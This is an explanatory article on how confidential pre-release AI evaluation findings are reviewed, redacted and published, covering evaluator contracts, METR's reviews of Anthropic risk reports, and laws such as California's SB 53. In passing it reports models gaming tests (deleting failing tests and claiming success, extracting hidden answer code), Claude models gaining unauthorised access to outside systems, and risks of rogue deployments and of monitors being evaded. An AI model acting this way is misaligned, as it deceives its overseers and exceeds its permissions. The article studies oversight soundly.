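# How confidential pre-deployment AI evaluation findings reach the public and get distorted

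## Who tests unreleased models and what their contracts let them say

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before the model is released. Testers may check how much the model helps someone trying to grow a dangerous virus, whether it can break into a computer network without human guidance, or whether it deceives the people who give it tasks. The developer (the company that trains the model) uses the results to decide whether to release the model and what safeguards to add. Governments use them to learn what to expect from upcoming models.

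Outside testing of unreleased AI models is only a few years old. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023, and the British government began building its own testing team that November. Most of this work is confidential. An outside tester signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what the tester may reveal. What the public hears about a model's dangers therefore depends a good deal on who tested it, what they got to see and what they signed.

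### Who tests, and on what terms

The developer's own staff run the core tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large developers, describes outside testing as a complement to that internal work. An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some organisations an early version of a model to run their own tests on. Others only review OpenAI's methods. For example, before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outsiders to criticise the procedure because few of them had the equipment to repeat it. Subject specialists also try scenarios from their own field and score how much the model would help a novice.

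The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a survey of nine developers by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gives a fair idea of who tests unreleased models. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to Apollo Research, which looks for deception, to SecureBio for biology and to Irregular for hacking. It also gave the model to two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, also had early access but lacked the capacity to run its own tests on GPT-5.5. Anthropic named AISI as the tester of Claude Opus 4.7. Google DeepMind named three organisations for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta named eight for Muse Spark, including the consultancy Deloitte. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had commissioned no such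 testing, and the survey found no public mention of any by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

How much evaluators can find depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the replies, sometimes along with the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and lets evaluators use their own data to train the model further. White-box access gives them a complete view of the internals. Evaluators often get only black-box access, and they can miss a dangerous ability because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

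What evaluators can learn also depends heavily on whether they can test a model without its safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to do so. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version, which answers every request however harmful. Some evaluators do get this kind of access. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought.

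The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but some evaluators have had less time. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that their longest-serving evaluator had between two and three weeks. UK AISI estimated that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and write-up, while full expert probing and experiments with human volunteers can take several weeks. By that estimate, one week is enough to run automated tests and perhaps do a little more.

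Tests described as "before release" can finish after a company has started using the model itself. OpenAI reported that its outside tests finished after the model was in broad use inside the company, while Meta reported that its outside tests finished before broad internal use.

OpenAI offers all its evaluators payment, in cash or free use of its models, and states that no payment depends on the results. Google DeepMind also pays evaluators. METR declines compensation but accepts access and free usage from developers, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI lists METR, AISI and CAISI, but not Apollo, Irregular or SecureBio, as having no financial ties to it. Evaluators probably depend more on access than on money, because they need the developer's permission each time they test an unreleased model.

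### What a finding consists of

A finding is a test result together with the conditions under which the testers obtained it. If a newspaper reports that an unreleased model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks, readers can learn almost nothing from that number without knowing the conditions.

One missing detail is which checkpoint the evaluator tested. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and developers keep training after they hand one over. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the version it tested and the version it released, and that the model's summary document did not mention them. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer testing windows make this problem worse, because an evaluator with 20 business days may be testing a version that differs noticeably from the one the public gets.

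In a statement about hacking tests, OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying capabilities rather than how the public product ordinarily behaves. A model that scores 60% with its safeguards off could be released as a product that refuses nearly every such request, or as one whose safeguards a determined user could easily bypass. A separate test of the safeguards is needed to tell which.

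Readers also need a baseline to interpret the number, such as the score of an older model, a rival's model, or a person working without AI. UK AISI builds baselines for all its tests, using either the best existing models or people, who may be experts or novices depending on the danger being tested. The newspaper's 60% is unremarkable if last year's model solved 58% of the tasks, but striking if that model solved 5% and skilled professionals manage 40%.

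Finally, results depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots and asked them questions as a user would. Testers now often give a model software tools and let it work through a task in many steps, and better tools can raise the score with no change to the model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* accordingly says an assessment should disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the result. These are sensible things to disclose, but NDAs tend to cover them.

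### Why the findings stay secret

Developers and evaluators give three reasons for confidentiality, and none of them is silly.

Trade secrets are the most common reason given for confidentiality. A model under test is an unannounced product, and information about its performance is commercially valuable. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with deeper access, such as to the probabilities the model assigns to each word, may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

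Some results are also kept confidential because they would help attackers. Attackers could follow a report that explains how testers got past a model's safeguards. The transcript of a successful biology test may contain the dangerous information that makes the result alarming.

National security is the reason that applies most to government testers. To judge whether a model's help with a weapon would matter, UK AISI notes, one often needs highly sensitive information about specific routes to harm and about the people who might take them. A bare pass or fail on such a test can give away what the government worries about. (In the United States some of this testing is classified.)

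In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept much of this, although they want far more outside scrutiny of developers. They write that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret anyway. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that logs the questions could use them in training and spoil the test, so evaluators ask for guarantees that it keeps no record.

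METR's (2026) rules for its own staff show most clearly how far the habit of secrecy reaches. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when both people in the conversation know which model it is. They may not put revealing names in calendar entries, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms. They should avoid betting on public prediction markets about matters where they may have inside knowledge. They should also avoid denying that METR has access to a model, even when the denial would be true, because a refusal to answer about another model would then suggest that METR has access to it. Outside official communications, they should avoid remarks like "no lab currently has anything close to this", since a listener could reasonably assume the remark was based on what METR has seen.

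### OpenAI's contract excerpts

Brundage and colleagues observe that developers grant access through custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. The main exception is the appendix to OpenAI's November 2025 post, which reproduces passages from its agreements with evaluators.

OpenAI calls the passages illustrative, and they come from more than one agreement, so nobody can deduce a particular evaluator's duties from them. Some use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator. Another uses "Receiving Party" and "Researcher" and is more permissive, so it matters whether an evaluator is under supplier or researcher terms.

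OpenAI's supplier terms treat as confidential any information about its business, products, techniques or research that an evaluator receives or gains access to during the work. They also cover the evaluator's own work product, so a report that an evaluator writes about a model starts out as OpenAI's confidential information. The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already held, or that it rightfully received from someone else.

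**Outputs of non-public models.** A clause on research publications extends the definition to OpenAI's "Non-Public Models and outputs thereof", and to anything the evaluator creates or discovers using such a model. OpenAI gives no separate reason for including outputs, but an obvious one is that they show what a model can do. Without this clause, an evaluator could keep the model itself secret and still publish everything the model wrote, which would tell competitors most of what they wanted to know.

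The definition of "non-public" includes individual "versions and snapshots" that OpenAI has not released by the evaluator's proposed publication date. An output that is confidential in April can therefore no longer count as non-public in May, if OpenAI has released the version that produced it. A snapshot that OpenAI never releases stays non-public.

OpenAI's supplier terms let evaluators use their work for research, teaching and academic publication if they meet three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not disclose confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI must approve it "in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Even a text with nothing confidential in it therefore needs approval. The published passage sets no deadline for OpenAI's reply and does not list the grounds on which it may refuse.

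The terms for researchers are looser. A researcher may include information in a non-commercial publication if OpenAI has approved it in writing or if it comes from a version that OpenAI has made generally available.

Under the researcher terms, researchers must keep each piece of information secret for two years after it is disclosed to them, but trade secrets must stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, broadly, information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. A training method could qualify for decades. The supplier passages contain no time limit.

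The supplier terms list "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" among the things the evaluator must keep confidential. This may be the most important clause for outsiders, because an evaluator bound by it cannot explain what it has agreed not to say, and readers cannot tell whether its silence about a danger means that it found nothing, never looked, or is not allowed to say. OpenAI lifted some of that secrecy for its own contracts by publishing the excerpts.

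The one remaining exception in the researcher terms is for disclosures that a law or a court order requires, if the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. An official can therefore get a finding this way only with the legal power to demand it.

### A fault in a checkpoint that never ships

Suppose an evaluator receives a checkpoint from OpenAI in March and finds that the model, when asked to fix a broken program, sometimes deletes the failing tests and then reports success. The evaluator tells OpenAI, which retrains the model. The version released in May no longer does this.

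Before the launch, both sets of terms require the evaluator to get written permission to discuss the fault with anyone except OpenAI. An evaluator that followed METR's house rules would not even confirm that it had a model to test.

The May version becomes public at launch, and the evaluator can run its test again on that version. Under the researcher terms it may publish the result without asking, but under the supplier terms it must still submit the text. The new test finds nothing because the fault is gone. The March result remains confidential because OpenAI never released the March snapshot. OpenAI can allow the evaluator to describe that result, mention it in the system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards), or do neither. If it does neither, the evaluator's published report is accurate, but readers never learn that the fault arose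 or that outside testing caught it. They miss a warning about how such models can turn out, and OpenAI gets no credit for fixing the fault.

Two years on, the researcher terms allow the evaluator to describe the March fault unless it is a trade secret. It would be hard to argue that a plain description of the misbehaviour is a trade secret, but an account of which training step caused it might well qualify. The excerpt provides no quick way to settle a dispute, so a cautious evaluator would probably ask OpenAI anyway. The supplier passages, however, still require the evaluator to get permission, because the snapshot is still unreleased.

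After two years, the news would be stale in either case, because several newer models would be out. METR's list of its own evaluations includes GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, less than eleven months later.

### What other developers allow

No other large developer has published comparable contract text, so the best comparison comes from questionnaires. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index covered eight developers, and five answered its survey (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The entries below rest largely on the companies' own descriptions.

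| Developer and model | What evaluators may publish | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tests of the released model: no approval needed. Tests from before release: only with approval | Its own summaries, which evaluators check for accuracy, and agreed excerpts, with OpenAI having the final say |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction | Its own summary of the main findings |
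| xAI, Grok-4 | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction | Did not name its evaluators |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No right to publish stated | Reports by its own staff, based on the evaluators' data; did not name the evaluators |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Their own reports after release, with no approval needed | Not stated |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No information | No information |

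Z.ai's terms look the most liberal, but the evaluator it named was an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the subject was "general safety issues". The right to publish matters only if the academy wants to use it. OpenAI's first entry is also less generous than it sounds, because once a model is on sale, anybody can test it and publish the result. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 with no company involvement. Permission matters for results from before the release, and none of the American developers grants that without review.

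By the 2026 edition, Google DeepMind had begun to name its evaluators, though it still published only "high level summaries" and had final control over their content. OpenAI added a category that is missing from the table, for findings that stay internal because the evaluator prefers it. Its examples were certain tests by AISI and CAISI.

### The argument over review

OpenAI defends its right of approval on two grounds, confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy argument is stronger than critics tend to allow. An evaluator with two weeks to test an unfamiliar model can easily mistake a broken testing setup for a weak model, or overrate an ability it had no time to retest, and the developer is well placed to notice such errors. Hazardous detail is also a good reason to require approval, at least for the passages that contain it. Developers also provide models without safeguards, and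 describe how their monitoring works, because they trust that evaluators will not make either public.

Some evaluators accept review of their reports before publication. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that its report on GPT-5 had lost details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought such a review reasonable for a public document that nobody intended as a "robust formal oversight artifact".

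That qualification concedes a lot, because many readers do treat these reports as oversight. Brundage and colleagues object that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, so outsiders cannot know whether anyone softened or withheld bad news. They propose giving companies a structured chance to correct errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. Correcting errors and withholding hazardous detail do not require a veto over the whole text. METR reports that the post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications team as well as its legal team, which is hard to explain by those two purposes alone. METR attributed the requirement to the sensitive information it had received.

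METR, which refuses payment, says the cuts to its GPT-5 report did not matter. Its statement is real evidence, but only about a report that was published. If a developer blocked a report under terms that made both the finding and the contract confidential, outsiders would see no sign of it. Other arrangements are possible. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the published text.

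### The channels

A channel is a route by which a finding reaches people who did not take part in the test. The main ones are:

- published reports, meaning developers' system cards and the reports that evaluators issue themselves;
- government releases, in which bodies such as AISI and CAISI publish some of their own results;
- private briefings, where a developer or evaluator tells officials what it will not tell the public;
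- leaks, in which somebody passes on a finding without permission;
- hints, where a person who knows a finding and may not state it lets something show, or outsiders read meaning into a silence.

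## Published reports: summaries, approvals and redactions

Published reports are the easiest channel to follow, because METR has described how several of its own came to be published. Usually, the evaluator first sends the developer a private report. The developer checks it for mistakes and confidential material, then writes its own summary for the system card. The evaluator may publish a separate report if its contract allows.

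METR's test of GPT-5 went through this process quickly. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025 and published its evaluation on 7 August, the day OpenAI launched the model. Sato's list of cuts included context about the interim report, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, changed in those six days. OpenAI gave the test one subsection of its GPT-5 system card, which also covers matters such as whether the model refuses prohibited requests. GPT-5 was a family of models, and METR's full report did not make clear which one it had tested. The system card subsection was clearer, and Sato pointed to the card when replying to a reader that the model was gpt-5-thinking.

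### What a summary loses

METR's November 2025 report on its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, opens with METR's own summary. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The table compares the opening summary with the rest of the report.

| Subject | METR's opening summary | The rest of METR's report |
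|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes | The same, but 3 hours 28 minutes without seven faulty tasks, and 3 hours 50 minutes if cheating counts as success |
| Tasks the model completes 80% of the time | Dropped | Tasks of about 30 minutes |
| The next six months | Low risk if trends hold | A worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, still too short in METR's view to be catastrophic |
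| OpenAI's assurances to METR | Shortened to a mention | A list in summary form, which METR had not verified, with one item kept confidential |
| Whether the model hid its abilities | Dropped | No sign of it, though METR called its own evidence weak |
| Risks outside the test | Dropped | Alignment, misuse, weapons and persuasion, among others |

The opening summary is accurate. It keeps the main result and an honest range, and METR wrote it without a developer's interest in looking good. But it leaves out most of what a sceptical reader would need to disagree with METR. A developer that describes the same test in a few paragraphs of a system card has to cut at least as much, and it also chooses what to cut.

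Even the full report omits some information. METR needed to know whether its assumptions about OpenAI's future progress were reasonable, and on that point the list of assurances records only that OpenAI shared confidential information. Readers can see that this information is missing and that it bears on the six-month forecast, but they have to trust METR about its content.

A single number sometimes cannot summarize a test. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to more than 11,000) when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures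 a robust measurement, so a summary that quoted only the 11-hour figure would be accurate but misleading.

METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI itself had shared. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it reported changing no conclusions because of that review. Like Sato on GPT-5, METR warned against treating the report as robust oversight.

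### Reviewing a risk report with the redactions removed

Anthropic has tried a different arrangement, the risk report, in which the developer argues that the danger from its models is low and an outside reviewer checks the argument. Anthropic published the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025 as practice for obligations it might later take on under its own safety policy. It covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

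METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how such a review works. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team two versions of a draft, one complete and one with the redactions Anthropic proposed to make before publication. METR also saw the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early checkpoint.

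Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were true, whether those reasons outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. The public version marked each redaction where it occurred.

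Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's assessment. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 could not be dramatically more capable than its predecessor. A good way to check this is to look at how much more computation went into training it, but Anthropic had redacted that information. After METR recommended a summary, Anthropic added a statement that it had shared an estimate with METR. The public did not see the estimate, and METR could not directly verify it.

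The review's most useful result came from a follow-up question. Developers read a model's chain of thought to catch bad intentions, but this works poorly if training has taught the model to keep such thoughts out of it. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, and Anthropic answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about this in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

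The people who wrote the first answer apparently had not checked closely enough, though nothing suggests they were dishonest. Someone who read only the published report would have had little reason to question that answer. METR also planned to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. The answers remain confidential.

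Private review also led to smaller improvements in the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems before publication, so readers who see only the final version will get a more favorable impression of how well Anthropic first argued its case.

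### When private answers change the verdict

METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR pointed out that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

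Anthropic's private answers mattered more. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and the replies moved its opinion in both directions:

- METR had a significant objection to Anthropic's evidence that training did not reward power-seeking. It reduced this to a minor one after Anthropic described further scans of its training tasks and a human check of the 4% that one scan had missed.
- Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was markedly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR worried slightly less about the model and slightly more about uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.
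- Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be trusted on much the same grounds. Partly because of what it learned privately about the changes in training, METR thought the difference too large for that.

None of this counts as redaction, because Anthropic had never put it in the report. METR noted that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave each piece out. The harmlessness of the five redactions therefore does not show that nothing important is missing, though a reader may assume it does. Reviewers can compare two versions of a document much more easily than they can judge a document against everything the company knows.

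METR handled revisions well. Anthropic changed the report during the process, and METR published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March (METR, 2026). It recommended the first review because that one covered the report as METR originally received it. Readers can see what Anthropic's first attempt looked like, which the pilot had mostly hidden.

A related review shows that a summary saying only "METR agreed" can leave out serious objections. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It agreed because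 of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research. Redactions were not the problem, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that section.

### Four companies in one report

Each of these reviews dealt with a single company's own argument. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that between mid-February and mid-March 2026 the agents plausibly could have started small ones, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

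Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

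The report also opens with a redaction statement, in which an evaluator tells readers whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. METR stated that, except where the text notes otherwise, none of the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions. This is much more useful than no statement, but METR itself judged what was important. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where they had been removed.

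METR openly described the other compromises. Any company could leave without public notice any time before it approved the use of its information. METR needed a fairly strong reason to object to a redaction, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It avoided inviting comparisons between them. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment.

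That last admission is probably less serious than it sounds, because any careful author cuts claims they can't defend. But METR listed it among the effects of its need to stay on good terms with the companies, and an evaluator in that position may well judge an embarrassing claim less defensible than a flattering one.

Readers can reasonably take the main conclusion as METR's own view, held after seeing far more than the public did. The conclusion was uncomfortable for the companies, which is some evidence that they did not write it. Readers can also assume that METR knew of no withheld fact that would overturn it.

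Readers can conclude much less about any one company. Because METR let companies anonymise their information and avoided comparisons, the lack of criticism of Google, for example, is not evidence that Google did well. The list of four names also doesn't prove that only four companies took part. The company with the worst results would have had the most reason to leave. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, the public text would look the same.

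### The reviews of autumn 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) to "low", up from "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded to that estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, which they attributed mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling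 out misalignment".

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the Opus 4.6 review, by contrast, the redacted text had barely affected METR's conclusions. Anyone who read only the August report would have been too confident in the monitoring. After October, readers knew that the report had made the monitoring look too strong, but not by how much.

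Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. A company that lets a reviewer publish such a criticism deserves some credit. The reviewers had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators, and they expected future terms to be different.

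Under the new arrangement, a METR team of six got almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), editor of a Japanese news site. The first large report, published on 5 November 2026, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks and drew on some fifteen interviews and internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use.

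METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can check part of the evidence. On a combined index of many benchmarks, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

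According to the redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

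Anthropic's reason is plausible, since faster competitors could make the whole field more dangerous. But readers lose a lot in this case, because METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can trust a competent evaluator to report a clear-cut result, but a second opinion would be very useful when the evaluator found the evidence ambiguous, and nobody without access can give one.

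The public version also lost information through less precise wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of the August report said about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version stated that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

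Both versions can be defended as true, but a reader of the public one could easily picture a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5 and would see no black bar as a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

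Close access also helped Anthropic learn about its own models, because it had to show its evidence to somebody else, as with the checklist in 2025. A redaction statement would not record this benefit. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how staff found a fourth incident, from January. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, they noticed a set that the search had missed, and the incident was in it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

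### The review by a Claude model

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also gives about two pages to a Claude model's review of its own developer's misalignment assessment. One of the review's criticisms was that Anthropic had redacted an incident in full.

The complaint is fair. When a company removes a technical detail from its account of an incident, readers still learn roughly what the model did and how serious the incident was. If the company removes the entire account, readers know only that something happened, and must wait for someone like METR to tell them whether it supports or undermines the company's rating.

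Anthropic trained Claude, the reviewer, and the assessment concerns whether models like Claude can be trusted. A model with hidden bad aims would have every reason to approve a reassuring report, so Claude's approval is worth very little as evidence of safety. Its criticism is more useful, especially when readers can check it, as they can when it concerns how much of an incident Anthropic left in the public text. Claude can also read a very long report closely at almost no cost and check its argument reasonably well, but it cannot replace a reviewer whom the company does not control.

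The same report has a section on changes to Anthropic's rules about the scope of redactions. Anthropic sets these rules under its own safety policy and can change them again, and only the law can require a developer to publish information it wants to keep confidential.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most developed of the American state laws. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require developers to publish what the evaluators wrote, or to let the evaluators publish it themselves.

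Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Anthropic's labels in the Opus 4.6 report, intellectual property and public safety, closely match two of these grounds.

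The duty to give reasons for redactions helps, but no independent party has to confirm that the reasons are true. METR's corrections to Anthropic's labels in early 2026 were small, but Anthropic had invited the scrutiny. A developer that invited no one could label far more material as trade secrets. The main deterrents are that California's attorney general can seek penalties, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the full text still exists if a court asks for it. The example of "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests that a statement can be far from informative without being false.

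New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, requires safety frameworks to be published. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. These reports go to officials, so the shorter deadline does not by itself mean the public learns of incidents sooner. New York's legislators brought the act close to California's law before its effective date, and developers will probably write one set of documents to satisfy both.

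Illinois goes further than California in one respect: its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Somebody outside the company would then check its account, which addresses the weakness in the Californian model. It is still unclear how much of the auditor's reasoning readers will see, and by 2028 the models that Anthropic and METR argued about in 2026 will be long out of date.

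The EU's code of practice distinguishes more sharply between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. Developers that sign the code give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risks, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish a summarised version only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The code also asks developers to give the AI Office any available reports from independent evaluators, subject to existing confidentiality duties. European officials should therefore see much more than Californians can read, although the European public may see no more than Americans do.

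### Whether the promised audits will be public

The newest promise of outside scrutiny is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

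Both deadlines concern what the companies do internally, not the publication of an audit. The emphasis on internal controls suggests that auditors will mostly examine whether a company follows its own procedures. A company that did so could pass such an audit even if its model were dangerous. METR's job, by contrast, was to judge how dangerous the models are.

Full publication is unlikely, for the reasons that led Anthropic to redact the November assessment. A shorter public document would still be useful if it named the auditor, described what the auditor saw, gave the verdict and included a redaction statement. The companies could agree to that without revealing trade secrets. If the audits stay wholly private, a company can announce that it passed, and readers will know less than they learned from METR in November, when they at least got a list of the evidence withheld from them.

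## Government testers: what they learn and what they publish

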